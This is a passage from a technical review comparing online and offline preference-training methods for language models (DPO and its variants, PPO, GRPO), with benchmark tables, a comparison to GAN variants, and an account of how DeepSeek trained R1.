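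The separate proxy preference models were also better than the offline policies at telling good answers from bad. They reached 70–90% accuracy on the training pairs, while the offline policies peaked at about 70%. But a policy's accuracy did not predict how well it wrote. Online policies classified the original pairs with slightly less than 50% accuracy, yet wrote better answers than the offline policies.

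To test whether IPO's loss caused the gap between online and offline training, Tang and colleagues replaced it with plain imitation of the better answer in each pair. Online training still did better on two of three datasets, but offline training caught up on Chatbot Arena. With imitation, the shuffled online data worked about as well as the online run. Coverage therefore seems to explain the gap for an imitation loss, but not for a loss that also makes some answers less likely.

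Finally, they trained larger policies, with up to 11 billion parameters. The gap between ordinary offline and online training narrowed slowly. Training on the shuffled data caught up faster on two of three tasks, which suggests that coverage matters more as models grow. They tested only three sizes of an older model family, so the results don't show whether the gap would close completely.

Tang and colleagues conclude that sampling from the current policy is what matters. They reached this conclusion mostly by eliminating alternatives, so it is still unclear how the sampling helps. They also point out that an offline method with a regularly refreshed dataset is effectively an online method.

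### When fresh samples matter less

The benefit of fresh samples also depends on the task. Tajwar and colleagues built artificial tasks with a known true reward. In one, the best answer was the shortest possible, which the SFT model rarely wrote, and PPO with fresher samples learned faster and made more progress. In another, the best answer had the dataset's average length of 203, which the SFT model often wrote, and freshness made little difference. Negative gradients also helped more when the policy had to move far from its starting point. DPO clearly beat imitation of the preferred answers in those cases, and the two performed about equally otherwise.

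A team may therefore lose little by using fixed data to make a model more reliable at something it already does quite often. Fresh samples should matter more for skills the model rarely shows.

Fresh samples and the negative gradient worked best together. On the tasks with unusual best answers, online DPO learned faster than offline DPO, PPO or imitation of fresh samples, and ended with a better policy. Tajwar and colleagues explain that sampling supplies relevant answers and the negative gradient gets a stronger signal from each batch. They warn that online DPO won't always beat PPO. They also found that PPO did about as well with eight updates on each sample as with one, so a developer can save some of the compute used for generation by reusing answers.

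*Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) reports a similar interaction for image generators. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, online DPO beat offline DPO on all five quality measures, with win rates against the original model 3 to 19 points higher. Imitation worked better offline, because the images in the dataset were better than those the model generated in a few steps. Imitation needs good examples, whereas DPO seems to gain more from examples that resemble the model's own output.

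### How fresh the answers have to be

Fully online training is awkward because generation and training have to take turns. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested how much of this alternation developers can avoid. The system, at Meta, kept two copies of the model, a generator that wrote answers and a trainer that learned from them. The synchronisation interval s is the number of updates the trainer makes before sending its new parameters to the generator. Training is fully online when s = 1 and offline when s = ∞, in which case the starting model writes all the answers. Iterative DPO usually has a large s because it refreshes the answers once per round, and Meta's six rounds of post-training for Llama 3 were an extreme case.

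Lanchantin and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics problems and ordinary user requests. A program checked the mathematics answers, and a reward model scored the others. The offline runs used the same scoring as the other runs, so the DPO runs differed mainly in how recently the answers had been sampled.

| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval, GPT-4 as judge | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
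| none (starting model) | 47.4% | 27.3% | 32.0% |
| Offline DPO (s = ∞) | 53.7% | 53.2% | 39.4% |
| Semi-online DPO (s = 100) | 58.9% | unstable | unstable |
| Semi-online DPO (s = 10) | 57.2% | 81.6% | 61.1% |
| Semi-online DPO (s = 5) | not tested | 78.7% | 58.5% |
| Online DPO (s = 1) | 58.7% | 83.1% | 62.8% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 75.2% | 59.1% |

The AlpacaEval columns show win rates corrected for answer length. On Math500, a set of 500 competition problems, the standard errors are between 1.1 and 1.6 points, so the last five methods score about the same wherever the team ran them. Offline DPO gained about half as much as the others. On user requests, it gained about a quarter as much as online DPO with GPT-4o as the judge and nearly half as much with the older GPT-4, so the size of the gap also depends on the judge.

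GRPO's loss is quite different from DPO's, but with fresh answers the two methods performed almost equally well, and DPO was slightly ahead on most measures. In these experiments, then, DPO's poor results came from its old data, and its loss did no visible harm. The evidence comes from one 8B model and fairly short runs, so it can't rule out a larger difference between the methods with much more compute.

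In Xu and colleagues' study, iterative DPO did much worse than PPO on programming problems, but some of the DPO pairs contained solutions from the dataset. Lanchantin and colleagues skipped any prompt for which the model found no correct answer, so their pairs contained only the model's own answers.

#### What a longer interval saves

Suppose that generating a batch of answers takes one minute on one group of GPUs, and training on it takes one minute on another. With s = 1, the trainer waits for the answers and the generator then waits for the new parameters, so each update takes two minutes and each group is idle half the time. With s = 10, the generator can produce ten batches in a row while the trainer works one batch behind. Ten updates then take 11 minutes, or 1.1 minutes each. With s = 100, each update takes 1.01 minutes, so in this example an interval of 10 already gives nearly all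 the possible saving.

The actual savings depend on the software, and Lanchantin and colleagues did not measure a speed-up. They expect the benefit to increase with s, because a developer can split the work of generating a whole interval's answers across many machines. A long interval also makes the code simpler. At the extreme, generation and training can be separate programs that exchange files, as they were for Llama 3. A developer still needs a reward model or a checking program, but does not need a value network or a tightly coupled training loop.

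On user requests, training with an interval of s = 100 was too unstable to use. The team had only 1,000 prompts for this task, so 32 updates were already a full pass over them. Even at short intervals, DPO training often diverged suddenly until the team raised a small constant in the optimiser. On mathematics, answers could shrink to almost nothing if the team never updated the reference model. Online DPO is easier to run than PPO, but harder than offline DPO, which became popular because it was easy to run.

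These runs also show over-optimisation outside a simulation. The reward model gave long answers higher scores, so answers to user requests grew longer during training, and Lanchantin and colleagues had to correct for length when choosing a checkpoint. Online DPO on user requests alone nearly doubled the AlpacaEval score with GPT-4o as judge but cut Math500 from 47.4% to 35.0%. Reaching a method's ceiling on one measure can thus lower its score on another. When they trained on maths problems and user requests together, the model reached 57.3% on Math500 and 65.6% on AlpacaEval.

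### Coverage and unlabelled samples

One theoretical explanation is that fresh samples keep the policy away from answers about which the data contain no information. Song and colleagues prove bounds on how far a trained policy can fall short of the best one. The shortfall is at most proportional to

C · √ε

where ε is the average squared error of the learned reward on answers from the reference model. C is the coverage constant. It is the largest value that π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) can take for any policy that training might produce, and it measures how badly a small error on familiar answers can grow on unfamiliar ones.

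For DPO, C must cover every possible policy. A policy that always wrote a nonsense string with a reference probability of e^−1000 would have a ratio of e^1000, and the bound would be useless. Online RL computes its KL penalty on the policy's own fresh answers, so it can hold the policy within a limited divergence of the reference model. C then must cover only the policies within that limit. Song and colleagues acknowledge that even this smaller constant can be very large, so the theorem shows that DPO needs better coverage than online RL but does not predict the size of the gap.

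They also used the idea to build HyPO, a hybrid method that applies DPO's loss to the fixed pairs and adds a KL penalty computed on fresh samples. These samples need no labels, so HyPO needs no reward model. On Reddit summaries, HyPO raised the win rate from 42.2% to 46.4% with a 1.4-billion-parameter model and from 44.4% to 50.5% with a 2.8-billion-parameter model. KL divergence fell from 45 to 27 for the smaller model and from 69 to 49 for the larger. In chat, DPO had lowered the MT-Bench score of Llama 3 8B from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO kept it at 8.09.

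HyPO uses fresh answers only to keep the policy close to the reference model, which isolates one benefit of sampling. This helps, but HyPO still scored below published PPO results on the summaries. PPO's remaining advantage presumably comes from scoring the fresh answers.

### Checking as the easier task

It is puzzling that scoring the fresh answers helps. Human choices determine the preference dataset, the dataset determines the reward model, and the reward model labels the new answers. By the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, none of these steps can add information about the original human preferences. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) add to the puzzle by proving, much as Rafailov and colleagues had, that online and offline training lead to the same policy. The proof assumes that reward models and policies can represent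 the same reward functions and that training finds the exact optimum.

In practice the results differed. Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models, a family of small open models, to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO with the same settings for every policy. In the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries per post, a reward model ranked them, and the top and bottom ones became a pair. The reward model came from the same starting model and the same human comparisons as the offline policy. Online DPO was still 10 to 12 points ahead in win rate, whether they used the full dataset or only fractions of it. It even improved a policy that had already finished offline DPO, without any new human labels. (The policy wrote all its summaries before the round began, so this was closer to one round of iterative DPO than to training with s = 1.)

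Swamy and colleagues then looked for a cause. Better control of KL divergence couldn't explain everything, because both versions had the same form of regularisation. They considered whether redundant samples might make optimisation easier, but nearly tripling the number of prompts hardly helped. The difference that stood out was that the reward model predicted held-out human choices better than DPO's implicit reward did, as Huang and colleagues had also found, and was better at picking the best of many new summaries.

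Their explanation is the generation-verification gap, which means that for many tasks, checking an answer is simpler than producing one. In their maze example, learning a checker only requires learning that paths which reach the exit without crossing a wall are better than all others, while learning a policy from examples requires learning the right direction at every junction. A maze with 50 junctions and three directions at each has 3^50, or about 7 × 10^23, possible policies, but the rule for checking a path can be stated in one sentence.

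The argument then goes as follows:

1. Training tends to find simple functions first, and needs fewer examples to learn them, even when a network is large enough to represent complicated ones.
2. If the true reward is simple, a modest preference dataset is enough to learn a good reward model.
3. RL then looks for a policy that is optimal for this reward model. In effect, it searches only among policies that are optimal for some simple reward.
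4. Offline DPO searches among all policies, including many that fit the same pairs but are optimal only for complicated rewards. It needs more data to rule these out.

Sampling therefore uses compute to work out what the reward model's information about human preferences implies for the policy, without adding to that information.

DPO's implicit reward doesn't avoid the difficulty. In theory it can represent the same rewards as a separate reward model, but it is harder to learn because the policy assigns probabilities token by token, and each one has to reflect how good the answer can still become after that token. In the maze, this means knowing at every junction which directions still lead to the exit. Converting a policy into a reward takes only a logarithm, but converting a reward into a policy requires solving the RL problem.

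#### Tests of the explanation

If the explanation is right, the online advantage should disappear when checking is no easier than generating. Swamy and colleagues tested two such cases. When the model wrote two-word summaries, which take little planning, online DPO gained only about one point over offline DPO. In the second case, the reward was ROUGE-L, which scores how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with a human reference. A checker would have to know every reference summary, and a model that knew them could copy them. Online DPO gained nothing here, although another pass of offline DPO still helped slightly, so the policy had not yet reached its limit.

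They also tested whether normal summaries are easier to check than to write. A reward model much smaller than the policy chose the best of many summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy, and a larger one did no better.

These results fit the hypothesis, but other explanations would predict some of them. There are far fewer two-word summaries than long ones, so a fixed dataset covers more of the possibilities and the coverage argument also predicts a smaller gap. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model had no access to the references, so its labels may have been poor, which would harm online training even if the hypothesis were false. The experiments covered only summarisation, with small models.

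The explanation holds only if checking an answer is easier than generating one, training can exploit this difference, and preference data is scarce. With unlimited data, offline DPO should catch up, although the gap showed no sign of closing at the largest dataset Swamy and colleagues had. There is little to explain when a program checks the answers, as in Lanchantin and colleagues' mathematics runs, because the program has the correct result and each check therefore adds new information.

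### Replies and costs in 2026

If the benefit comes from the reward model, a developer might be able to use one without generating new answers. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) tried this in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*. They first compared offline DPO with three rounds of iterative DPO on Pythia models, using labels from a golden reward model. Iterative DPO performed better, and a separate preference model estimated the golden model's preferences more accurately than the DPO policy did.

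DP3O trains a separate preference model and uses its estimates as soft labels for the original pairs. Suppose a labeller preferred answer A, but the preference model gives A only a 60% chance of being preferred. Ordinary DPO treats the labeller's choice as certain, while DP3O can move the label towards 60%. Zhang and colleagues report that their method performs about as well as iterative DPO and takes about 42% less training time.

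This supports the view of Swamy and colleagues that a separate model is easier to learn, but that can't be the whole explanation. Tang and colleagues also used a separate preference model to label the shuffled online data for their offline training, and Lanchantin and colleagues used the same reward model or checking program for every method. Both teams still found a gap. Zhang and colleagues themselves think fresh data is probably part of the explanation.

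Fresh answers are also of limited use without a good labeller. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) compared a dedicated reward model with a fine-tuned "weak teacher" as labellers for online DPO on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. The weak teacher gave much worse results, and size does not explain the difference because both labellers were built on models with 0.5 billion parameters. The paper suggests that a weak teacher would need regular updates to keep up with the changing policy.

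The policy also limits what online preference methods can learn. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) notes that these methods can learn only from what the model writes. If the model never solves a problem, there is no correct answer to prefer.

Much recent work tries to reduce the computation needed to generate fresh data. Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs*, choose the most useful prompts before the model generates full sets of answers. Earlier selection methods generated answers to every prompt and then discarded many of them, which saved training time but not generation time. The new method cut total computation to about a third on models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, without lowering their scores.

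Some developers of research agents, which work through long series of steps, still avoid online training. *OffSeeker* (2026) cites the high cost of online RL as its reason for using offline DPO. After SFT, the model attempted each task several times, and the developers paired its two best attempts with its two worst, which gave about 21,000 pairs. These pairs therefore matched the policy at the start of training but grew stale as the policy changed. Swamy and colleagues expect online training to have a greater advantage on long tasks like these, where fresh samples are also most expensive.

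## What cheap iteration produced: variants of DPO and of GANs

A team using offline DPO can run many experiments with the resources needed for one PPO run. If running more experiments improves a method, DPO should have improved quickly, and its ceiling might have risen to PPO's. Within two years of DPO's release, researchers had published at least 19 variants, most of which change only the loss function. A new loss can raise the ceiling, or it can make the old ceiling easier to reach by making training less sensitive to the choice of settings.

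### IPO, KTO and SimPO

IPO, whose loss Tang and colleagues used to compare online and offline training, was designed to address overfitting. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) rewrites the objective behind RLHF and DPO in terms of q, the chance that a labeller prefers the policy's answer to an alternative. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, both methods maximise the average of log( q / (1 − q) ), minus the KL penalty. Raising q from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 to the log term, while raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.31. At 100% the log term is infinite, so the best policy never writes the losing answer, however heavily β weights the KL penalty.

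Small samples often make a preference look certain when it isn't. If labellers prefer an answer 80% of the time, three of them will all choose it 51% of the time, and a pair with only one label always looks certain. PPO is partly protected because its reward model never fits an infinite gap. IPO replaces log( q / (1 − q) ) with q itself, which can't exceed 1. This leads to the squared loss from the DeepMind experiments, ( β · gap − ½ )². With β = 0.1, training stops widening the gap once the preferred answer's probability relative to the rejected one's has grown by a factor of about 150. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on toy problems with a few possible answers.

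KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation) removes the need for pairs. Most feedback that companies collect is a thumbs up or down on a single answer, which DPO can't use. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, borrowed from prospect theory, a theory in psychology on which people judge an outcome as a gain or loss from a reference point. If r is an answer's log-ratio to the reference model, the loss in its simplest form is

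1 − σ( β(r − z) ) for a good answer, and 1 − σ( β(z − r) ) for a bad one

The reference point z is an estimate of the policy's KL divergence from the reference model. If good answers are scarce, a developer can give them more weight.

KTO also differs from DPO in how it treats surprising labels. If labellers call an answer good but the policy makes it so unlikely that β(r − z) is −6, the answer's influence on training is about 1% of the maximum. DPO does the opposite and gives a pair the most weight when the policy most strongly contradicts the label. KTO is therefore safer if the label is a mistake, but it can also ignore correct labels that are hard to learn. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Ethayarajh and colleagues raised the score of Zephyr's SFT model from 39.0% to 53.5% with KTO, but only to 40.0% with DPO. They still concluded that no single loss is best everywhere.

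SimPO removes the reference model. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, noticed that DPO trains a log-ratio, but a model writes text using its own probabilities, without a reference model. After DPO training, the preferred answer had the higher average log-probability per token in only about half of the training pairs. SimPO uses this average as the reward:

L = −log σ( β · (average for y_w) − β · (average for y_l) − γ )

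The constant γ is the margin by which the preferred answer's score should exceed the rejected one's. Averaging over tokens matters because long answers have low total probabilities. If a preferred answer of 100 tokens has a log-probability of −120 and a rejected one of 40 tokens has −60, the rejected answer has the higher total, but the preferred one has the higher average (−1.2 against −1.5). Without the averaging, SimPO did worse than DPO.

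Meng and colleagues tuned DPO and eight other losses, then compared them on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark judged by GPT-4 Turbo. The table shows length-corrected win rates for the three variants described above.

| Starting model | DPO | IPO | KTO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SFT on public data | 15.1% | 11.8% | 13.1% | 21.5% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 26.8% | 20.3% | 24.5% | 32.1% |
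| Llama 3 8B, SFT on public data | 18.2% | 14.4% | 14.2% | 22.0% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 40.3% | 35.6% | 33.1% | 44.7% |

SimPO beat DPO by 4 to 6 points. Of the other seven losses, six never beat DPO, and the seventh, which adds a length penalty, was slightly ahead of it in three of the four set-ups. So by mid-2024 SimPO's developers had already found that most other variants did not improve on a properly tuned DPO. An independent test was desirable because the main exception was their own variant.

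### Twenty losses on the same data

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, March 2026) compared DPO with 19 of its variants. Li trained a Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters using each method, with five random seeds per method. The preference pairs were the model's own answers to GSM8K's training questions, and only the loss differed between methods.

| Loss | GSM8K accuracy | Difference from DPO | p-value |
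|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9% | +4.1 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.6% | +3.9 | 0.019 |
| IPO | 52.4% | +2.6 | 0.061 |
| KTO | 50.5% | +0.7 | 0.62 |
| DPO | 49.8% | | |
| AlphaPO | 41.7% | −8.1 | 0.020 |
| SimPO | 38.2% | −11.5 | below 0.0001 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the two losses were equally good. Researchers often accept a result when p is below 0.05, but 19 independent comparisons at that threshold have a 62% chance of producing at least one false positive. Li therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons and lowers it to 0.0026. No variant beat DPO by this standard, and only SimPO was significantly worse.

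Li's data are too noisy to support the conclusion that the choice of loss is worth about one percentage point. DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points, and with five runs each, a variant whose scores varied as much would need to lead by about six points to pass the corrected test. The study is good evidence against very large gains, but it could easily have missed a gain of three or four points, which is several times PPO's average lead in Ai2's comparison.

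The software also had a bug in how it passed on the random seed. Twelve of the 20 losses ended training at exactly the same value with all five seeds, so it is unclear how independent those runs were. Li fixed the bug and retrained DPO, IPO, KTO and SimPO with three seeds each. All three IPO runs then scored higher than all three DPO runs, by 3.2 points on average.

SimPO's poor result may come from its settings. Li writes that each variant ran at its published defaults, but lists β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5 for SimPO, while Meng and colleagues recommend β between 2.0 and 2.5. The margin per token is γ/β, which is between 0.2 and 0.75 at the recommended settings and 5 at Li's. To meet Li's margin, the tokens of the preferred answer would have to be about 150 times as probable, on average, as those of the rejected one.

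Such a margin is practically unreachable, so the gradient barely weakens during training. With β = 2 and γ = 1, a pair's weight in the gradient falls from 0.73 to 0.27 as the gap between the two averages grows from 0 to 1. With Li's settings, it falls only from 0.62 to 0.60. Rafailov and colleagues had found that a version of DPO without such a declining weight can cause a model to degenerate.

Giving every loss the same learning rate, 10⁻⁶, also favored some losses over others. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend 5 × 10⁻⁶ for KTO, since its best rate is usually 2 to 10 times DPO's. Li argues that most users run the variants without tuning each one separately. The ranking therefore shows which loss works best without separate tuning, and is weaker evidence of each loss's performance ceiling.

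### The order at different model sizes

Li also compared the main methods at four sizes, adding SFT on correct solutions and a form of online RL, a version of GRPO.

| Training | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 19.6% | 31.2% | 10.7% | 75.8% |
| SFT | 34.0% | 54.4% | 18.4% | 76.4% |
| DPO | 34.0% | 49.1% | 14.4% | 83.9% |
| IPO | 34.5% | 52.2% | not run | 81.4% |
| KTO | 33.8% | 51.2% | 15.3% | 80.2% |
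| SimPO | 26.1% | 38.7% | 6.9% | 85.8% |
| Online RL | 32.5% | 58.0% | not run | not run |

(The 1.5B figures come from the runs after the bug fix.)

Online RL was slightly behind DPO at 0.5 billion parameters and nine points ahead at 1.5 billion. Li attributes this to the larger model solving enough problems to learn from its own successes. PPO had similarly helped Xu and colleagues' code model only at larger sizes. Online RL needed two GPUs and 2.8 GPU-hours per run, compared with 0.33 GPU-hours for DPO. Li did not test it above 1.5 billion parameters, so the study can't show whether its lead would have lasted.

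At 7 billion parameters, SimPO went from last place to first, partly because of the format of the answers. An answer counts as correct in the table only if it appears in the expected form. Before training, the 3B model scored 10.7% under this strict rule and 62.9% under a more lenient one. Under the lenient rule, DPO comes first among the 7B models with 85.0%, followed by IPO (83.1%), KTO (82.5%), SimPO (81.0%) and SFT (80.3%).

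Li also used a different training method for the 7B model, adding adapters (small matrices trained while the original parameters stay frozen) instead of updating every parameter as in the main runs on smaller models. To check whether this caused the reversal, Li tried adapters with 3B parameters in the base model and found they made little difference. But formatting errors dominated the scores at that size, so the check is weak.

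The differences between methods hardly carried over to other tasks. At 1.5 billion parameters, the best and worst of five methods were 19 points apart on GSM8K, but only 0.5 points apart on the harder MATH problems and on a set of general reasoning tests. On this data, a team that wanted a broadly better model would have gained almost nothing from the choice among these methods.

### A benchmark that tuned each method

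*RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025), a larger comparison from Google, tested 17 algorithms in more than 3,500 runs, using 2-billion-parameter Gemma models. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues. The researchers tuned each algorithm separately for each task, trying three values each of the learning rate, the KL penalty and one algorithm-specific setting. They used a 7-billion-parameter model as a judge to measure how often each trained model beat its SFT starting point.

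| Method | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75% | 68% |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | 69% | 69% |
| DPO (online) | 69% | 69% |
| IPO | 69% | 51% |
| Best-of-N cloning | 68% | 58% |
| REINFORCE | 64% | 67% |
| PPO | 58% | 59% |
| KTO | 57% | 59% |
| SLiC | 48% | 52% |

Spangher and colleagues name IPO, DPO, REINFORCE, GRPO and best-of-N cloning as the consistent leaders, though IPO barely beat the SFT model on dialogue. REINFORCE is a much older and simpler RL algorithm than PPO and has no clipping, while best-of-N cloning trains a model to imitate the best of several sampled answers. No DPO variant they tested beat DPO, and only IPO matched it, on summaries. They did not test SimPO.

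These figures are noisy because each win rate rests on 200 prompts, with a standard error of about three points, and the judge was right only about 70% of the time. GRPO's lead over DPO on summaries could be chance, but PPO's deficit of 10 or 11 points is harder to attribute to chance. That deficit is still poor evidence about offline DPO, because the DPO in this benchmark collected new preferences during training.

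Most methods, including DPO on every task, did best at the lowest learning rate in the search, 10⁻⁷, so a lower one might have improved them further. The limited search probably hurt PPO most. Its third tuned setting was the sampling temperature, and the search left out batch size and advantage normalisation, which had made a large difference for Xu and colleagues. Spangher and colleagues acknowledge that tuning a single algorithm more thoroughly might give better results than their broad survey. They also warn that a broken model can still get a high reward. In one example, the model's whole answer was a repeated fragment of a word.

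### The same pattern in image generation

Something similar had already happened in image research with generative adversarial networks (GANs), introduced in 2014. A GAN consists of two neural networks. The generator turns random numbers into images, and the discriminator estimates the probability D that an image is real. Training alternates between them, so the generator gets better at producing images that the discriminator rates as real, while the discriminator also improves.

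The original GAN paper already contained two losses for the generator. The generator minimises log(1 − D) on its own images in the minimax version and maximises log D in the non-saturating version. Both reward images that look real, but the non-saturating loss gives a larger gradient when the generator is still bad, about 99 times larger if D = 0.01. Many variants followed. The Wasserstein GAN (WGAN), for instance, replaces the discriminator's probability with an unbounded score and limits the size of its parameters.

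In *Are GANs Created Equal?* (2017), Lucic, Kurach and colleagues at Google Brain compared seven GANs, nearly all with the same network architecture. They tested each GAN with 100 random combinations of settings on each of four image datasets, then retrained the best combination 50 times with different seeds. They measured quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), where lower is better. FID compares the means and covariances of the features an image classifier extracts from real and generated images. Reproducing the experiments would take nearly seven years on one GPU.

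| GAN | Digits (MNIST) | Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | Objects (CIFAR-10) | Faces (CelebA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax | 9.8 | 29.6 | 72.7 | 65.6 |
| Non-saturating | 6.8 | 26.5 | 58.5 | 55.0 |
| WGAN | 6.7 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 41.3 |
| WGAN with gradient penalty | 20.3 | 24.5 | 55.8 | 30.0 |

Lucic and colleagues found no evidence that any variant consistently beat the non-saturating GAN. Most variants reached similar scores with enough tuning, and a worse algorithm could beat a better one if it was tuned much more. A paper can therefore report an improvement that comes entirely from tuning the new method more than the methods it is compared against.

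Li cites this result as a parallel to the DPO variants, but the scores are more mixed than the conclusion suggests. WGAN did at least as well as the non-saturating GAN on all four datasets, and clearly better on clothing and faces. But when the team narrowed the search to settings that had worked on the clothing images, the non-saturating GAN transferred well to the other datasets, while WGAN was more sensitive. This looks like a small version of the choice between DPO and PPO, since WGAN reached better scores after a full search but the non-saturating GAN needed less tuning.

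Unlike DPO, GANs were notoriously hard to train. *A Large-Scale Study on Regularization and Normalization in GANs* (Kurach, Lucic and colleagues, 2018) attributes the large number of GAN variants to the method's success in applications combined with the lack of a way to measure its failures. Having many variants therefore doesn't by itself show that experiments are easy to run, because researchers can also keep proposing improvements to a difficult method if nobody can measure progress reliably.

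Lucic and colleagues had warned that larger networks and harder images might reveal bigger differences between GANs. Later GANs, which changed the architecture as well as the loss, did differ. *StudioGAN* (2022), a software library and benchmark covering 30 GANs, found that StyleGAN2 tended to produce more varied but lower-quality images than BigGAN, and was harder to train on datasets with very different classes of images.

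From about 2021, diffusion models displaced GANs in most image generation. A diffusion model is a single network trained with a squared-error loss to predict the random noise added to a real image. Training is much more stable than for a GAN because there is no second network to keep in balance. Generation is slower because the model removes the noise over many steps, while a GAN needs only one pass. In this case the method that was easier to train also produced better images, and it came from a separate line of research rather than from another change to the GAN loss.

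### What the DPO experiments were good for

DPO variants took little compute. Li's 100 variant runs used about 30 GPU-hours, or roughly $90 at the study's assumed rental price. Researchers' time probably cost more, since each new loss also needed a derivation, a set of comparisons and a paper.

Some variants made DPO more dependable. *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* (2024) compared DPO, SimPO and length-normalised DPO over many settings. At their best settings, the three scored within 0.05 points of each other on average. But DPO's score dropped sharply between its best model and those in the top quarter, while the other two dropped less. A team that can do only a few runs would therefore expect a better model from one of the variants, even though the ceiling is no higher. Ai2 benefited from this line of work when it developed Tülu 3, where length-normalised DPO scored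 best in an early comparison.

Other variants reduced the time and memory needed for training or could use new kinds of data. SimPO, which uses no reference model, ran about 20% faster and used about 10% less memory than a standard DPO implementation. KTO can learn from ratings of single answers. In one experiment, Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded 90% of the good answers, and KTO still did better than DPO trained on the full set.

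The larger gains came from changing the data. Better preference data improved Ai2's models more than PPO did, and Meng and colleagues got much better results from SimPO when a stronger reward model ranked the answers. Lanchantin and colleagues gained five points on Math500 by giving DPO fresh answers, with the loss unchanged. These experiments take more resources than testing a new loss, which a researcher can do in an afternoon on a public dataset. DPO's low compute needs may therefore have led researchers to focus on the loss function, although they also allowed Ai2 to compare so many data mixtures.

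## Reasoning models and the return to reinforcement learning

In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released R1, an open model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, about the same as OpenAI's o1 (79.2%), whose parameters and training recipe were secret. DeepSeek had trained R1 largely with RL and published the recipe. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) treats R1 as the point at which large-scale RL became the centre of post-training. Until then, most open recipes had relied mainly on DPO after SFT, with RL as a short final stage if they used it at all.

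### How DeepSeek trained R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) begins with an experiment called R1-Zero, which applied RL to a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, without any SFT. The experiment used GRPO, which scores each answer against others to the same question and so needs no value network. At each step, the policy generated 16 answers to each of 32 questions. A program rewarded correct final answers and code that passed its tests, and gave a second reward for following the required format. Over 10,400 steps, the policy generated about 5.3 million answers, and its AIME accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The answers also grew much longer, although the reward didn't depend on length.

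R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To make a usable product, DeepSeek trained R1 in four stages:

1. SFT on a few thousand examples. R1-Zero wrote the solutions, DeepSeek kept the correct and readable ones, and human annotators and a language model rewrote them in a more conversational style.
2. RL with program-checked rewards, plus a reward for keeping the reasoning in one language.
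3. SFT on about 800,000 examples, starting again from the pretrained model. About 600,000 of them were reasoning answers sampled from the stage 2 model and kept only if correct. The rest covered tasks such as writing and translation.
4. RL on prompts of all kinds for 1,700 steps. Programs checked the reasoning tasks, while reward models scored helpfulness and safety, but only during the last 400 steps.

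| Model | AIME 2024 | Codeforces rating | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 1444 | 46.6% | 24.7% |
| R1 after stage 1 | 59.0% | 1534 | 71.7% | 50.1% |
| R1 after stage 2 | 74.0% | 1687 | 72.0% | 55.8% |
| R1 after stage 3 | 78.1% | 1746 | 78.1% | 62.1% |
| R1 after stage 4 | 79.8% | 2029 | 83.3% | 87.6% |

(Codeforces is a programming contest site that rates its competitors much as chess federations do.)

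The two RL stages improved different abilities. Stage 2 raised the AIME score by 15 points and the AlpacaEval win rate by less than 6. Stage 4 added less than 2 points on AIME but more than 25 on AlpacaEval, the kind of gain open developers had been using DPO to get. So DeepSeek still needed learned reward models for chat. Wang and colleagues think it could use them safely only because the earlier stages had already made the model's reasoning solid.

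All of this took 147,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H800 chips, or $294,000 at DeepSeek's assumed price of $2 an hour. Neither figure includes pretraining or the trial runs on a smaller model.

### Why open developers followed

One cause of the return to RL was the use of rewards checked by a program. Guo and colleagues avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because the policy tends to exploit them in long runs, and because retraining them takes compute and complicates the pipeline. Without a reward model or a value network, RL needs only two of PPO's four models, the policy and the reference model, which are the same two that DPO uses. Many later recipes also drop the KL penalty, so they don't need the reference model either. RL still has to generate text during training, but there is much less to build and tune.

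Rewards checked by a program made RL easier, but on their own they don't explain why developers returned to RL in early 2025, or why they chose it over DPO with fresh samples. Such rewards were already in use before then. The Tsinghua team had used them for code in April 2024, and Ai2 had used them for mathematics that November, when RLVR raised Tülu 3's average score by only 0.4 points. A program can also label preference pairs for DPO, as Meta did in its semi-online experiments.

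Open training libraries also contributed to the return to RL, but there is little evidence of how much. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a Swiss family of open models, used a modified copy of the open library verl for its RL stage, so its developers didn't have to write a distributed RL system from scratch. But open PPO libraries already existed in 2023, when most teams chose DPO. Better software also hasn't made RL easy for everyone. *StatLLaMA* (2026), a small project to adapt a Llama model to statistics, describes trying GRPO, running into several problems, and switching to DPO because it was more stable and straightforward.

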